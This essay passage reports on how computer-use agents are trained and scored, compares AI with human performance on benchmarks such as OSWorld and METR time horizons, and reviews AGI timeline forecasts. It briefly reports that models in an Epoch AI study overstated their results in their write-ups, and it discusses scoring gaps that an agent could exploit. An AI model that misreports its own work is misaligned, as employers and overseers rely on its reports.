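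ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, found by contrast in a pilot study that annotators' thoughts were nearly impossible to reconstruct afterwards (*UI-TARS-2 Technical Report*, 2025). It instead asked people to think aloud as they worked. It recorded experts, and also novices exploring unfamiliar software. The two findings are compatible if Claude's explanations helped because they contained Claude's own knowledge of the software, whether or not they matched what the annotator had thought.

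For the fine-tuning stage, ByteDance used a method much like DAgger. Its current model proposed each action in a live session, and an annotator accepted it or substituted a better one.

ByteDance then trained the model with reinforcement learning. Most of the computer tasks in this stage were in web browsers, but the model's score also rose from 43.0% to 47.5% on OSWorld's desktop tasks and from 64.6% to 73.3% on Android phone tasks. ByteDance added the model's successful attempts to the fine-tuning data for the next round, so the model was partly learning to imitate itself.

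Alibaba followed a similar plan on a larger scale. *Qwen-CUA* (Qwen Team and XLANG Lab, 2026) describes an agent with 397 billion parameters that sees only screenshots and acts only through the mouse and keyboard. It practised on about 40,000 tasks. People still supplied recordings of long personal workflows and of specialised programs such as Blender, because the agent would rarely discover the knowledge those programs require by trial and error. After each round, the team looked for tasks the model still failed, had other models demonstrate them again, and trained a fresh model on the improved collection. The resulting agent scored 86.2% on OSWorld-Verified, compared with 73.3% for Alibaba's general model Qwen3.7.

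### How a program scores a task

Practice on this scale requires thousands of tasks that a program can set up, score and reset. Real websites are unsuitable because they require logins, limit how often a visitor can make requests, and have no button that restores yesterday's state. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Gym*, therefore had AI models write 94 replicas of web applications, to which they added 16 desktop programs. Writing a single task by hand takes an expert hours, so AI models wrote the tasks too. For an accounting program, the process might go like this:

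1. A model writes an instruction, such as "Mark invoice 212 as paid and email the customer a receipt", and lists the invoices and customers that must already exist.
2. A "builder" model creates the starting state on one virtual machine and the correct final state on another.
3. A "scorer" model writes a program that gives any state a score from 0 to 1. It can see the instruction and both machines, but not how the builder made them.
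4. The builder and scorer revise their work until the scoring program can tell the starting state from the correct final one.
5. Other models vote on whether the task is clear and hard to cheat, and a capable agent attempts it to confirm that it is possible.

Once the agent in training finishes, the scoring program reads the application's data directly. It might give half a point if invoice 212 is now marked as paid and half if one receipt went to the right address. The agent can reach that state by any sequence of clicks, including one no person would use. Separating the builder from the scorer matters because a model that does both tends to check for its own construction steps instead of the result.

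Qwen-CUA's training then compares attempts at the same task. The agent makes 16 attempts, and attempt i, with score rᵢ, receives a weight:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

Here r̄ is the average score and σ is the standard deviation of the scores, which measures how much they vary. The weight replaces the reward R used in the simplest form of reinforcement learning. If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, r̄ is 0.25 and σ is 0.433, so each success gets a weight of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. The negative weights make the actions in failed attempts less likely.

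If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. The Qwen team therefore tried each task eight times beforehand and kept only those with both successes and failures. An agent that succeeds 1% of the time has less than an 8% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, but at 20% the chance is 83%. The main reason to begin with demonstrations is that they can make an agent succeed often enough to learn from practice. A full practice run for Qwen-CUA involved up to two million attempts and took about five days on 512 specialised processors.

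Skills learned in synthetic software carry over to real programs. In *SoftwareGym*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on runs in software written by an automated system. The share of OSWorld tasks the model completed at least once in three attempts rose from 41.4% to 57.0%.

The scoring and the replicas both have weaknesses that would matter in an office. Because the program inspects only the final state, an agent that deletes an invoice and recreates it gets the same score as one that edits it properly. No database entry shows whether a letter meant to persuade an angry customer is any good. The replicas in CUA-Gym also lack real login procedures, network delays and rare server failures.

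*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) points out that real desktop work rarely provides a reliable signal that a task is complete. For such tasks, ByteDance had its own model judge the attempts. In a test on 300 attempts that people had graded, the model passed too many failed attempts, but training with its judgements still improved the agent. ByteDance thinks this was because even failed attempts contain many correct steps.

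### How much each stage contributed

The published scores show how much each stage added, though they come from different tests and starting models:

| System | Test | Before demonstrations | After demonstrations | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA, 72 billion parameters | OSWorld-Verified | 5.0% | 45.0% | not used |
| UI-TARS-2 | OSWorld | not given | 43.0% | 47.5% |
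| UI-TARS-2 | 15 simple games (human score = 100) | not given | 44.3 | 59.8 |
| CUA-Gym, 35 billion | OSWorld-Verified | 54.5% | about 53% | 62.1% |
| CUA-Gym, 397 billion | OSWorld-Verified | 62.2% | not given | 72.6% |
| Qwen-CUA | the team's own held-out tasks | not given | 73.4% | 77.0% |

Demonstrations helped most when the starting model could barely use a computer. CUA-Gym's starting models could already do more than half the tasks. Fine-tuning the smaller one on 3,578 successful runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 made it slightly worse, and all of its improvement came from reinforcement learning. These scores don't show how the starting models learned to use a computer.

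The gain of 3.6 points for Qwen-CUA probably understates the value of practice, because it covers only the last of several rounds, and models from earlier rounds had already guided the choice of demonstrations. *PRO-CUA* (2026) provides a more direct comparison. On three web tests, reinforcement learning that graded individual steps consistently did better than cloning only the successful attempts.

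Practice can also teach habits that no demonstration contains. The smaller CUA-Gym model at first took about one action per turn. During reinforcement learning, it started combining predictable sequences, such as opening the File menu, choosing Export and selecting PDF, while still taking actions with uncertain results one at a time. This shortened its runs by 33% to 45% without making them less successful. Training did not reward the habit directly, but agents had a limited number of turns, and those that combined actions ran out less often.

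More demonstrations still help in some cases. In another CUA-Gym experiment, a model learned only by imitating Claude. Spreading 3,000 runs across 80 replicas instead of 10 helped modestly, and doubling the number of runs helped considerably more. At Meta, Andrew Bosworth had said that variety matters far more than volume, which wasn't true of these few thousand short runs but may be true of millions of hours of similar office work.

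### Player-1

*Player-1* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a small-scale example, a game-playing system trained first on demonstrations and then through practice. The researchers fine-tuned two of Alibaba's models on 6,044 demonstrations from 172 games, or 16.4 hours of play. Google's Gemini wrote the reasoning for each turn. The models then practised in 16 simple games that the researchers had built for skills such as aiming, driving and combat.

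The main test was 300 tasks in Minecraft, with eight attempts at each. Minecraft was not one of the practice games, although about a fifth of the demonstrations came from the recordings OpenAI had collected for its Minecraft model.

| Model | Before demonstrations | After demonstrations | After practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | 9.2% | 10.5% | 38.3% |
| 35 billion parameters | 7.8% | 23.4% | 41.0% |

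For the smaller model, sixteen hours of imitation added little skill by itself but made practice far more effective. During the first 100 rounds of practice, the version trained on demonstrations improved from 17.7% to 51.7% on the researchers' ongoing Minecraft evaluation. The version trained without them improved only from 12.7% to 16.7%.

The practice was also short, consisting of 51,200 games of at most 50 turns. At a fifth of a second per turn, that is no more than about 140 hours of play. OpenAI's Minecraft model had needed roughly 200,000 hours of practice to make diamond pickaxes, but making one is a much longer task than those Player-1 attempted, and the OpenAI model hadn't started from a language model.

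Practice improved some skills much more than others. The smaller model's success rate rose from 12.5% to 52.3% on combat tasks, but only from 6.6% to 10.4% on harvesting materials. Five of the practice games were about combat, which probably explains much of the difference. An office agent might similarly become excellent at the kinds of work its developers had built replicas for and remain mediocre at the rest.

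Clones trained on much more play did badly on the same tasks. NVIDIA's NitroGen, trained on 40,000 hours, completed none of them, and the largest model by Yue and colleagues completed 0.3%. These results support starting from a language model and adding practice, but they aren't a fair test of training on recordings, because Yue and colleagues' model has only 1.2 billion parameters and Ouyang and colleagues chose the tasks and the testing method.

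### GPT-6 Astra and the large AI companies

It is harder to tell whether the most capable commercial agents followed the same route. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, with computer use as one of its main features. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the model can work through spreadsheets, forms and web pages, often at superhuman speed (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). Since he started at OpenAI in 2015, the year before the company released Universe, he has been thinking about an AI that uses a computer as people do.

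Brockman connected this ability to the start of an "AGI era". He had once expected AGI to arrive in one big moment, but said it had come in pieces, and that it would be reasonable to call Astra the first model of that era. This is a looser standard than the one in OpenAI's charter, which is outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Filling in forms quickly falls far short of that. Forlini notes that using AI to operate a computer is still not mainstream for most people.

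Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said Astra's training involved the company's largest training run "by far", and that for the first time OpenAI had pretrained a model on more than 100,000 processors at its Stargate site in Texas. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). OpenAI also reports changing the mix of pretraining data and the grading during reinforcement learning to improve alignment. So Astra's training included both imitation and practice, but these statements don't reveal how much recorded computer use was in the data, or at which stage the model learned to use a spreadsheet.

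Anthropic released a trial version of computer use earlier, in 2024. It disclosed a figure for the computation behind most of its 2026 models, but that figure doesn't separate computer use from everything else. In 2025 the OpenCUA team complained that critical details of the best computer-use agents, including their training data, remained secret.

According to Ouyang and colleagues, Google DeepMind trained SIMA 2, an agent for video games, first on demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning with automatic scoring. The open recipe follows the same order for office software.

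The secrecy also makes the open systems weaker evidence, because several of them learned from runs by Claude or GPT models. *CUA-Lite* (2026), for instance, fine-tunes a small model on runs by GPT-5.5 before reinforcement learning. If GPT-5.5 itself learned from many human recordings, the small model would get some of the benefit, even though the recordings wouldn't appear in its list of training data.

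### Whether recordings or practice will matter more

Developers disagree about what is holding computer-use agents back. Standard Intelligence chose to train FDM-1 on recordings of computer use, without starting from a language model. The company's investors include Andrej Karpathy, according to SiliconANGLE's *Standard Intelligence raises $75M to develop efficient computer use models* (2026). Karpathy had argued that agents should start from language models.

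One argument for recordings is that they can cover work that other training methods miss. A developer can build replicas only of software it has thought of, and can score only results that a program can check. A recording of an experienced claims handler requires neither a replica nor a checking program. Weak early results from training on recordings aren't decisive. GPT-3 lost to smaller fine-tuned models on many tests in 2020, but developers went on to build more general systems by pretraining larger models. ByteDance, which uses all three stages, lists the scarcity of detailed recordings among the main obstacles.

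On the other view, language supplies most of the understanding and practice supplies the skill. A model can learn what an invoice is from thousands of accounting manuals, without a million recordings, but it has to try paying some invoices to find out where it goes wrong. CUA-Gym accordingly treats tasks with reliable scoring, rather than recordings, as the scarce resource. Scores were still rising at about 12,000 tasks, the largest number tested.

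The evidence so far favours practice, because the best open agents rely on it and training on OpenCUA's recordings alone achieved so little. But none of these experiments trained a leading model on millions of hours of video and then let it practise. The two approaches can also complement each other. *EvoCUA* (2026) reports a score of 56.7% on OSWorld, achieved largely by learning from synthetic runs, and concludes that further progress will depend on live practice.

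One experiment could separate the two views fairly well. A developer would take two copies of the same language model, pretrain one further on a million hours of screen video, and give the other a different kind of extra training that used the same amount of computation. Both would then get the same demonstrations and the same amount of reinforcement learning. If the video copy still led after reinforcement learning, and its lead grew with more video, recordings would be the better use of resources. If the lead disappeared, the video would have been an inefficient way to save some reinforcement learning.

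Earlier experiments don't provide this comparison. VideoAgentTrek compared models with and without video but had no practice stage, and Induction Labs reported Photon-1's computer-use score only after reinforcement learning. The test would also have to include tasks nobody had built a replica of, since recordings should help most there.

### Doing the work in code

Both sides of this dispute may overestimate the importance of using a mouse. A person might spend an hour clicking to rename 500 files, which an agent can do with one line of code. A recording of the person clicking would teach a model the slow method. Agents can also use application programming interfaces (APIs), through which one program sends requests directly to another. David Luan had cited the ability to learn from records of people at work as an advantage of screen-based agents, but this matters less if people rarely use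 the best method for a task.

Giving an agent a command line as well as the screen can improve its results a lot, but it doesn't always. On a test of hard questions that require searching the web, ByteDance's agent answered 7.0% correctly through the screen alone and 29.6% when it could also use a command line and other tools. On 184 tasks involving a fictional person's files and accounts, adding a command line reduced Qwen-CUA's average number of turns from 63.6 to 49.1, but its score fell from 58.7 to 55.1. The Qwen team thinks the model had not learned when to switch between the screen and the command line.

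Developers are now training agents to make that choice in the same two stages. *OS-Helix* (2026) warns that merely adding a code tool can disrupt skills the model already has. It begins by fine-tuning the model on runs in which Claude used both the screen and code. *HybridCUA* (2026) adds reinforcement learning on 3,000 tasks labeled by whether the command line is worth using. The agent earns a bonus only if it completes the task and its choice matches the label.

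OpenAI, however, presents using the screen as an advantage, advertising that Astra can work across websites, desktop programs and a company's internal tools "without APIs". Many older programs have no API, and TechRadar's *GPT-6 Astra lays the foundations for a new way of reasoning* suggests that businesses may no longer need to commission one. The Qwen team expects agents to use code where they can and the mouse for everything else.

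Developers could measure how much an agent needs the mouse by training it equally well to work with only the screen, only code and APIs, or both, then testing it on the same sample of office tasks each way. If code alone were enough for most tasks, computers could outperform most people at them without learning much from people's clicks.

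## How computers compare with people in late 2026

By late 2026 the best AI agents complete short desktop tasks more reliably than the people tested on them, and they match skilled programmers on many self-contained problems. But on real freelance projects, their work is as good as a professional's less than half the time. The people tested were students in one case and experienced specialists in most others. Hardly anyone has tested agents against a representative sample of adults, so we have to infer whether computers outperform most people.

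### Using a desktop computer

OSWorld-Verified comes closest to testing ordinary computer use. Its tasks involve files, spreadsheets, settings and creative programs, and software checks the result. The benchmark tracker gentic.news lists the human score as 72.4%. That figure comes from *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which tested computer science students who had not used the programs before. A typical task took them about two minutes.

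The best agents now score well above that. In August 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0% of the tasks in a single run with at most 100 actions per task, and the top system, Intelligence-Indeed Agent, completed 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). Computer science students are probably better with unfamiliar software than the median adult, so most adults would probably score lower than the students did, though someone who uses the same spreadsheet program every day might score higher. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the students, because the benchmark's developers fixed more than 300 faults in the tasks after the students attempted them.

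Scores on OSWorld 2, a newer version of the benchmark, depend heavily on whether partly completed tasks count. An agent that correctly updates nine out of ten customer records might score 90% with partial credit but zero under strict scoring. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% with partial credit and 41.7% under strict scoring, according to the tracker Steel.dev, which notes that Anthropic had modified some tasks and the grading. An agent from Simular, a company that helped create the benchmark, scored 73.0% and 28.25%.

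The latest model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 89.3% with partial credit on the OSWorld 2.1 tasks that can run offline, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic compares this only with other models, such as GPT-6 Astra at 79.5%, and gives neither a score without partial credit nor a human score. Partial credit is a fair measure if a person will finish the job anyway, but a poor one if an omission, such as failing to bill one customer out of ten, would go unnoticed.

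Models have also caught up on a test of learning unfamiliar software. In ARC-AGI-3, players must work out the rules of small video games without instructions, and they score higher by using fewer actions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game and leading models scored under 1%. By September, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra was more efficient than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But scores depend on the software around the model. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) reports that the later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one.

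### Paid professional work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects that professionals have already completed for pay. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the agent's score is the share of projects where its work is at least as good. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic now reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

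An agent as good as these professionals would match or beat them on at least half the projects, and on more than half if there were some ties, so 41.3% is closer to a professional's level than it looks. But a freelancer who comes second in such a comparison has usually still delivered something the client can use. The score doesn't show whether the agent's work on the other 58.7% of projects was nearly as good as the professional's or worthless.

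Most adults could not complete many of these projects, so even an agent that scored far below 41.3% might outperform the median adult on most of them.

Other tests of office work mainly rank models against each other. On AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work, Fable 5.2 met 66.1% of the marking criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 61.2%. Yet Opus 5.5 had a slightly higher Elo rating, which is based on head-to-head comparisons of the models' work. Meeting more criteria evidently doesn't always mean doing better work. On AutomationBench, which covers business workflows, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 53.9%. Without a human score, we can't know whether a competent office worker would get 50% or 95%.

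### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures ability by the length of task an agent can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. For other tasks it relies on estimates.
2. An agent attempts each task six times, and software scores the results.
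3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people needed.
4. The agent's time horizon is the point where that chance is 50%.

A simple curve of this kind is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the time people need, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and β is 1, the agent completes 94% of one-hour tasks, 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. The horizon isn't the time the agent itself spends working. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

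The people METR hires average about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities. In March 2025, METR measured the best time horizon at about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

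The exact number of hours is uncertain, partly because paying people to do very long tasks is expensive. For an earlier set of tasks, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 that would take people eight hours or more. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. If METR's testers were consistently slower or faster than typical professionals, by as much as one person usually differs from another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3, and the true figure for a 27-hour horizon would be 12 or 62 hours.

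A time horizon also averages very uneven results. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer would need to know which of these groups a task belongs to before giving it to the model.

Models did worse when METR's tasks required judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues report improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so the gap may be closing.

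### Forecasting

Forecasting requires judgement too, but it is easy to score once the event has happened. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus, using questions from May to August 2026. Each group combined its members' forecasts. The professionals' lead on a question is

100 × ln(p_professionals / p_bots)

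where each p is the probability that group gave to what actually happened. A lead of 20 points, which the professionals had in spring 2025, is like giving the right outcome 61% when the bots give it 50%. In summer 2026 their average lead was 0.26 points, which is like 50.1% against 50%. Wilson considers this a statistical tie.

Professional forecasters are much better at forecasting than most people, so a tie with them is strong evidence that the bots would beat the median adult. Nobody could have looked up the answers to these questions. But someone else had already decided what was worth forecasting and worded each question precisely. An analyst who must work out which of a company's problems matter does not get that help.

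### Easy questions and new methods

The same models can fail at questions that most people find easy. Kelly and colleagues (2026) at Google collected 544 such questions for *Humanity's First Exam*, starting from ones that at least one model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when a question counted only if the model answered it correctly on every repeated attempt and close variant.

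Random slips would produce roughly this result. A model that is right 97% of the time has only an 86% chance of getting five independent attempts all right. People make slips too, and starting from questions a model had already got wrong makes models look worse than a random selection would. The result still matters for office work, where an agent may process the same kind of invoice a thousand times.

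Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with errors on text. This is a problem for agents that work from screenshots, because an agent that misreads which of two boxes is ticked may approve the wrong payment even if it reasons perfectly. Working in code would avoid some of these errors, since a program can read a tick box's value directly.

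Models also struggle with very difficult work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) asked two models to invent a method for training AI, and compared their results with those of a method that researchers had recently developed and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method and still did not fully solve the task.

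The standard in that study was a published advance by specialists, which almost nobody could match, so failing to meet it doesn't show that a model is worse than most people at research. The exaggerated write-ups may matter more to an ordinary employer, who often has only the agent's own report to judge the work by.

### From clean tests to real work

A test that software can score needs complete instructions, all the necessary files and a right answer. For example, a payroll test might provide a file of hours worked and require an agent to calculate June's wages. In a real office, the file might be missing an employee who came back from leave on the 20th, and the clerk would be expected to notice and ask the employee's manager. An agent that is excellent at the test could still miss the omission and underpay the employee.

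In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects to METR's tests on these grounds, listing differences from real work that METR itself had acknowledged. The tasks don't involve working with others, and few require careful use of a limited resource or penalize mistakes. He concludes that the benchmark is almost no help in predicting whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That seems too strong, because a model that could not do clean tasks could hardly do messy ones. But METR's own results support part of his case. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged the overall quality of the work instead of relying on an automatic score.

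OpenAI has measured the difference in its own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents complete tasks without help:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Under the curve above with β equal to 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would complete about 90% of three-hour tasks and 82% of six-hour ones. OpenAI's agents therefore succeeded on real work about half as often as METR's best result would imply, although the two organisations used different tasks and possibly different models.

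Success also varied by the kind of work. OpenAI's agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running finished models, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The article adds that work that looks finished can still contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

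The gap looks larger at a higher standard of reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He finds that time horizons extrapolated from a general index of ability are 41 times as long as his estimate for Google and 33 times as long as his estimate for OpenAI.

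Part of this gap arises because METR's contractors see a project for the first time, so a task that takes them a day may take a member of staff an hour. Naam writes that METR put this difference at up to a factor of ten, which would leave a gap of three or four times to explain. His figure for OpenAI also rests on his own adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks. But an employer compares the agent with its own staff, so their familiarity with the project is a real advantage, which new agents mostly lack.

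Whether computers or people do better can also depend on the budget. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, as reported in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Using interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates, METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. It then gave six models up to $10,000 each. The best were more cost-effective than people on budgets up to $3,300, and some were not more cost-effective on any budget. METR considers the human figure very uncertain, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested.

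Computers can do routine work much more cheaply than people. Simular's agent cost $15.70 per OSWorld 2 task. GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task on a version of that test, which is not obviously faster than a person who knows the software.

### Experts and everyone else

Comparing computers with specialists can also be a stricter test than the forecast calls for, since the forecast is about most people. Most adults cannot program, so a model that completes only half of METR's two-hour tasks still does far better on them than the median adult.

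METR's task times somewhat understate the difficulty even for specialists, because METR averages only the successful attempts. If two programmers finish a task in four hours and a third gives up, METR still records it as a four-hour task. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts would raise the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%.

Whether a model seems to have overtaken people can also depend on how well the people were paid. The forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* estimates the task length, or horizon, beyond which people succeed more often than the model. With METR's testers, this horizon was absurdly long, as the title suggests. But if people with better incentives did about twice as well on the longest tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 would fall to 35.9 minutes.

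Specialist tests reveal little about tasks that nearly everyone practises, such as seeing which box is ticked or knowing that a colleague who writes "fine, whatever" is annoyed.

The table applies the main readings of the claim to these results. It covers only tasks people can do through a computer.

| Reading of the claim | Most relevant results | Does it hold in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Better work than the median adult, counting each kind of task equally | 86–90% on OSWorld-Verified, against 72.4% for students; a tie with professional forecasters; work that most adults have no training for | Probably |
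| Better work than the median practitioner on clean, self-contained tasks | Models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks | Often in software; unproven in most other fields |
| Better work than the median practitioner on whole projects | At least as good as a professional on 41.3% of Remote Labor Index projects | Not yet, but close on this test |
| Better work than leading experts | 15% and 2% of the gain from a recent human research method; no AI-designed test judged useful by METR's staff | No, where the work requires new ideas or judgement |
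| More reliable than most people | 86% when consistency was required on easy questions; 41.7% under strict scoring on OSWorld 2 | Probably not on easy visual tasks; unknown overall |
| Faster than skilled people | Several times faster on METR tasks the agent completes; about 40 minutes per OSWorld 2 task for GPT-6 Astra | Usually in software, when the agent succeeds |
| Cheaper for the same result | Cheaper than people only on budgets up to $3,300 in METR's contest, with older models | Often on small tasks; doubtful on hard ones |
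| Better at most tasks, weighted by hours or wages | None of these tests weights its tasks this way | Unknown |
| Able to work without help in a real workplace | 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks at OpenAI | Not for most tasks of several hours |

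## Forecasts of the date and how they have fared

Premise 6 is that all this can happen soon. Forecasters disagree about the date by decades, partly because they are predicting different events. In December 2024, AI researchers in a large survey typically gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

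### Asking AI researchers

The 2042 date comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has put similar questions to published AI researchers in four rounds since 2016. One question concerns "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts defines as AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. In the 2016 round, researchers gave this a 50% chance by 2061, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. A second question asks when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. With the earlier occupation dates that VentureBeat reports, the later rounds compare like this:

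| Round | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date for tasks hardly changed in six years, then moved twelve years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. OpenAI released ChatGPT between those two rounds.

The gap between the columns is strange, because occupations are made up of tasks. Machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. In the newest round it is 56 years later. The survey paper doesn't settle why the gap is so large, but it suggests that the different definitions and question formats contribute. Perhaps people think of surgeons and judges when asked about "every occupation", and of tests when asked about "every task".

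The survey also asks some people for the year by which a milestone has a given probability, and others for its probability by a given year. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the answers on tasks and occupations from the 2023 round and gets a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The same round can therefore produce a headline date of 2047 or 2073, and the article recommends quoting a range instead of a single year.

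Computers should outperform most people at most cognitive tasks considerably earlier than these dates, because "every task" includes physical work and tasks at which only a few people excel. The respondents may also have been poorly placed to judge. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the latest round and analysed 1,580 responses. Researchers at the leading companies, who see new models first, were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

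### Computing power, platforms and trends

Cotra's 2020 study, the source of the "virtual professional", based its forecast on computation rather than a poll. Cotra estimated how much computation a human brain performs, and used this to estimate how much it would take to train a transformative AI. The lowest estimate, about 10²⁴ operations, is what a brain performs while a child grows up. The highest, about 10⁴¹, is what our ancestors' nervous systems performed throughout evolution. Cotra weighted these and several estimates in between, then projected when someone could afford each amount as chips became cheaper, algorithms improved and developers spent more. The median forecast for transformative AI was about 2050.

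The highest estimate deserves little weight if David Luan was right that cloning what people already know is a shortcut past evolution.

In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030. She had come to think that AI able to automate AI research might be enough to transform the economy, and that developers might train it mainly on short tasks, which takes less computation. Anthropic has disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If those models are close to being virtual professionals, this is another reason to favour the lower estimates. The comparison is rough, because better algorithms let developers achieve more with each operation than they could in 2020.

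Forecasting platforms combine predictions from many people, who can revise them as news arrives. On Metaculus, the median date for the best-known question about general AI was roughly 50 years away in 2020, but by the end of 2024 it was about 2031. The question requires a single system to pass a long Turing test, do well on exams and programming problems, and assemble a model car. These precise terms make the forecast possible to score, but the assembly requirement means that the predicted date also depends partly on progress in robotics.

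Another method is to extend a trend. If a model's time horizon is now h and doubles every d months, it will reach a longer horizon H after

d × log₂(H / h) months.

METR's figures of a 27-hour horizon and a 3.6-month doubling time imply that models will reach a horizon of 1,800 hours, or one working year, after about six doublings. That would take 22 months, until September 2028. If the horizon doubled every seven months instead, it would take until mid-2030. The starting point matters less, since the date would be only about four months later if the true horizon today were 12 hours.

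This calculation doesn't show how long a horizon a computer would need to outperform most people at most cognitive tasks. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and a person can be good at a job without ever doing a year-long task alone. In 2025, when many readers took METR's first results to mean that AGI would arrive within five years, *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* similarly argued that the study revealed little about AGI and was, if anything, evidence against the most aggressive forecasts.

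### How some early statements turned out

Malone, Rus and Laubacher (2020) concluded in an MIT research brief, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, that complete human-level AI was "at least many decades away". The brief appeared in December 2020, a few months after OpenAI presented GPT-3. One of their reasons was that, for the 60 years since the field began, people had on average expected human-level AI in about 20 years. They also thought that the systems of the day could not reason as people do and usually could not act creatively.

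Only six years have passed, and "complete" human-level AI is a demanding standard, so their forecast could still be right. But their reasons look much weaker now that models can do original mathematics and match professional forecasters. The argument from the historical record was never strong, because a long series of failed forecasts is a good reason to distrust the next person who predicts 20 years but isn't evidence for 60.

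*How much white collar work could be automated using existing ML models?* (AM, 2022) appeared on the forum LessWrong in May 2022, shortly after the essay that called for a vast dataset of people using their computers. AM asked readers to suppose that AI progress stopped that day and that start-ups had a few years to build good tools around GPT-3 and similar models. AM asked whether this would automate 1%, 10% or 30% of office hours, and suspected that it could eventually add several percent to the world's output.

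A user called Dagon expected "a few percent over a few years". Dagon thought that most of the value of office work comes from judgement and from knowing who stands behind the work, and that people would shift from producing routine output to selecting and checking it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, thought AM hadn't gone far enough. He imagined a government that paid a million people to predict random internet text. GPT-3 would have taken all their jobs, because it was better than people at that task, which it was trained on. Perhaps models were mediocre at valuable work mainly because nobody had trained them on it. If so, developers should try training on a trillion examples of an important economic task.

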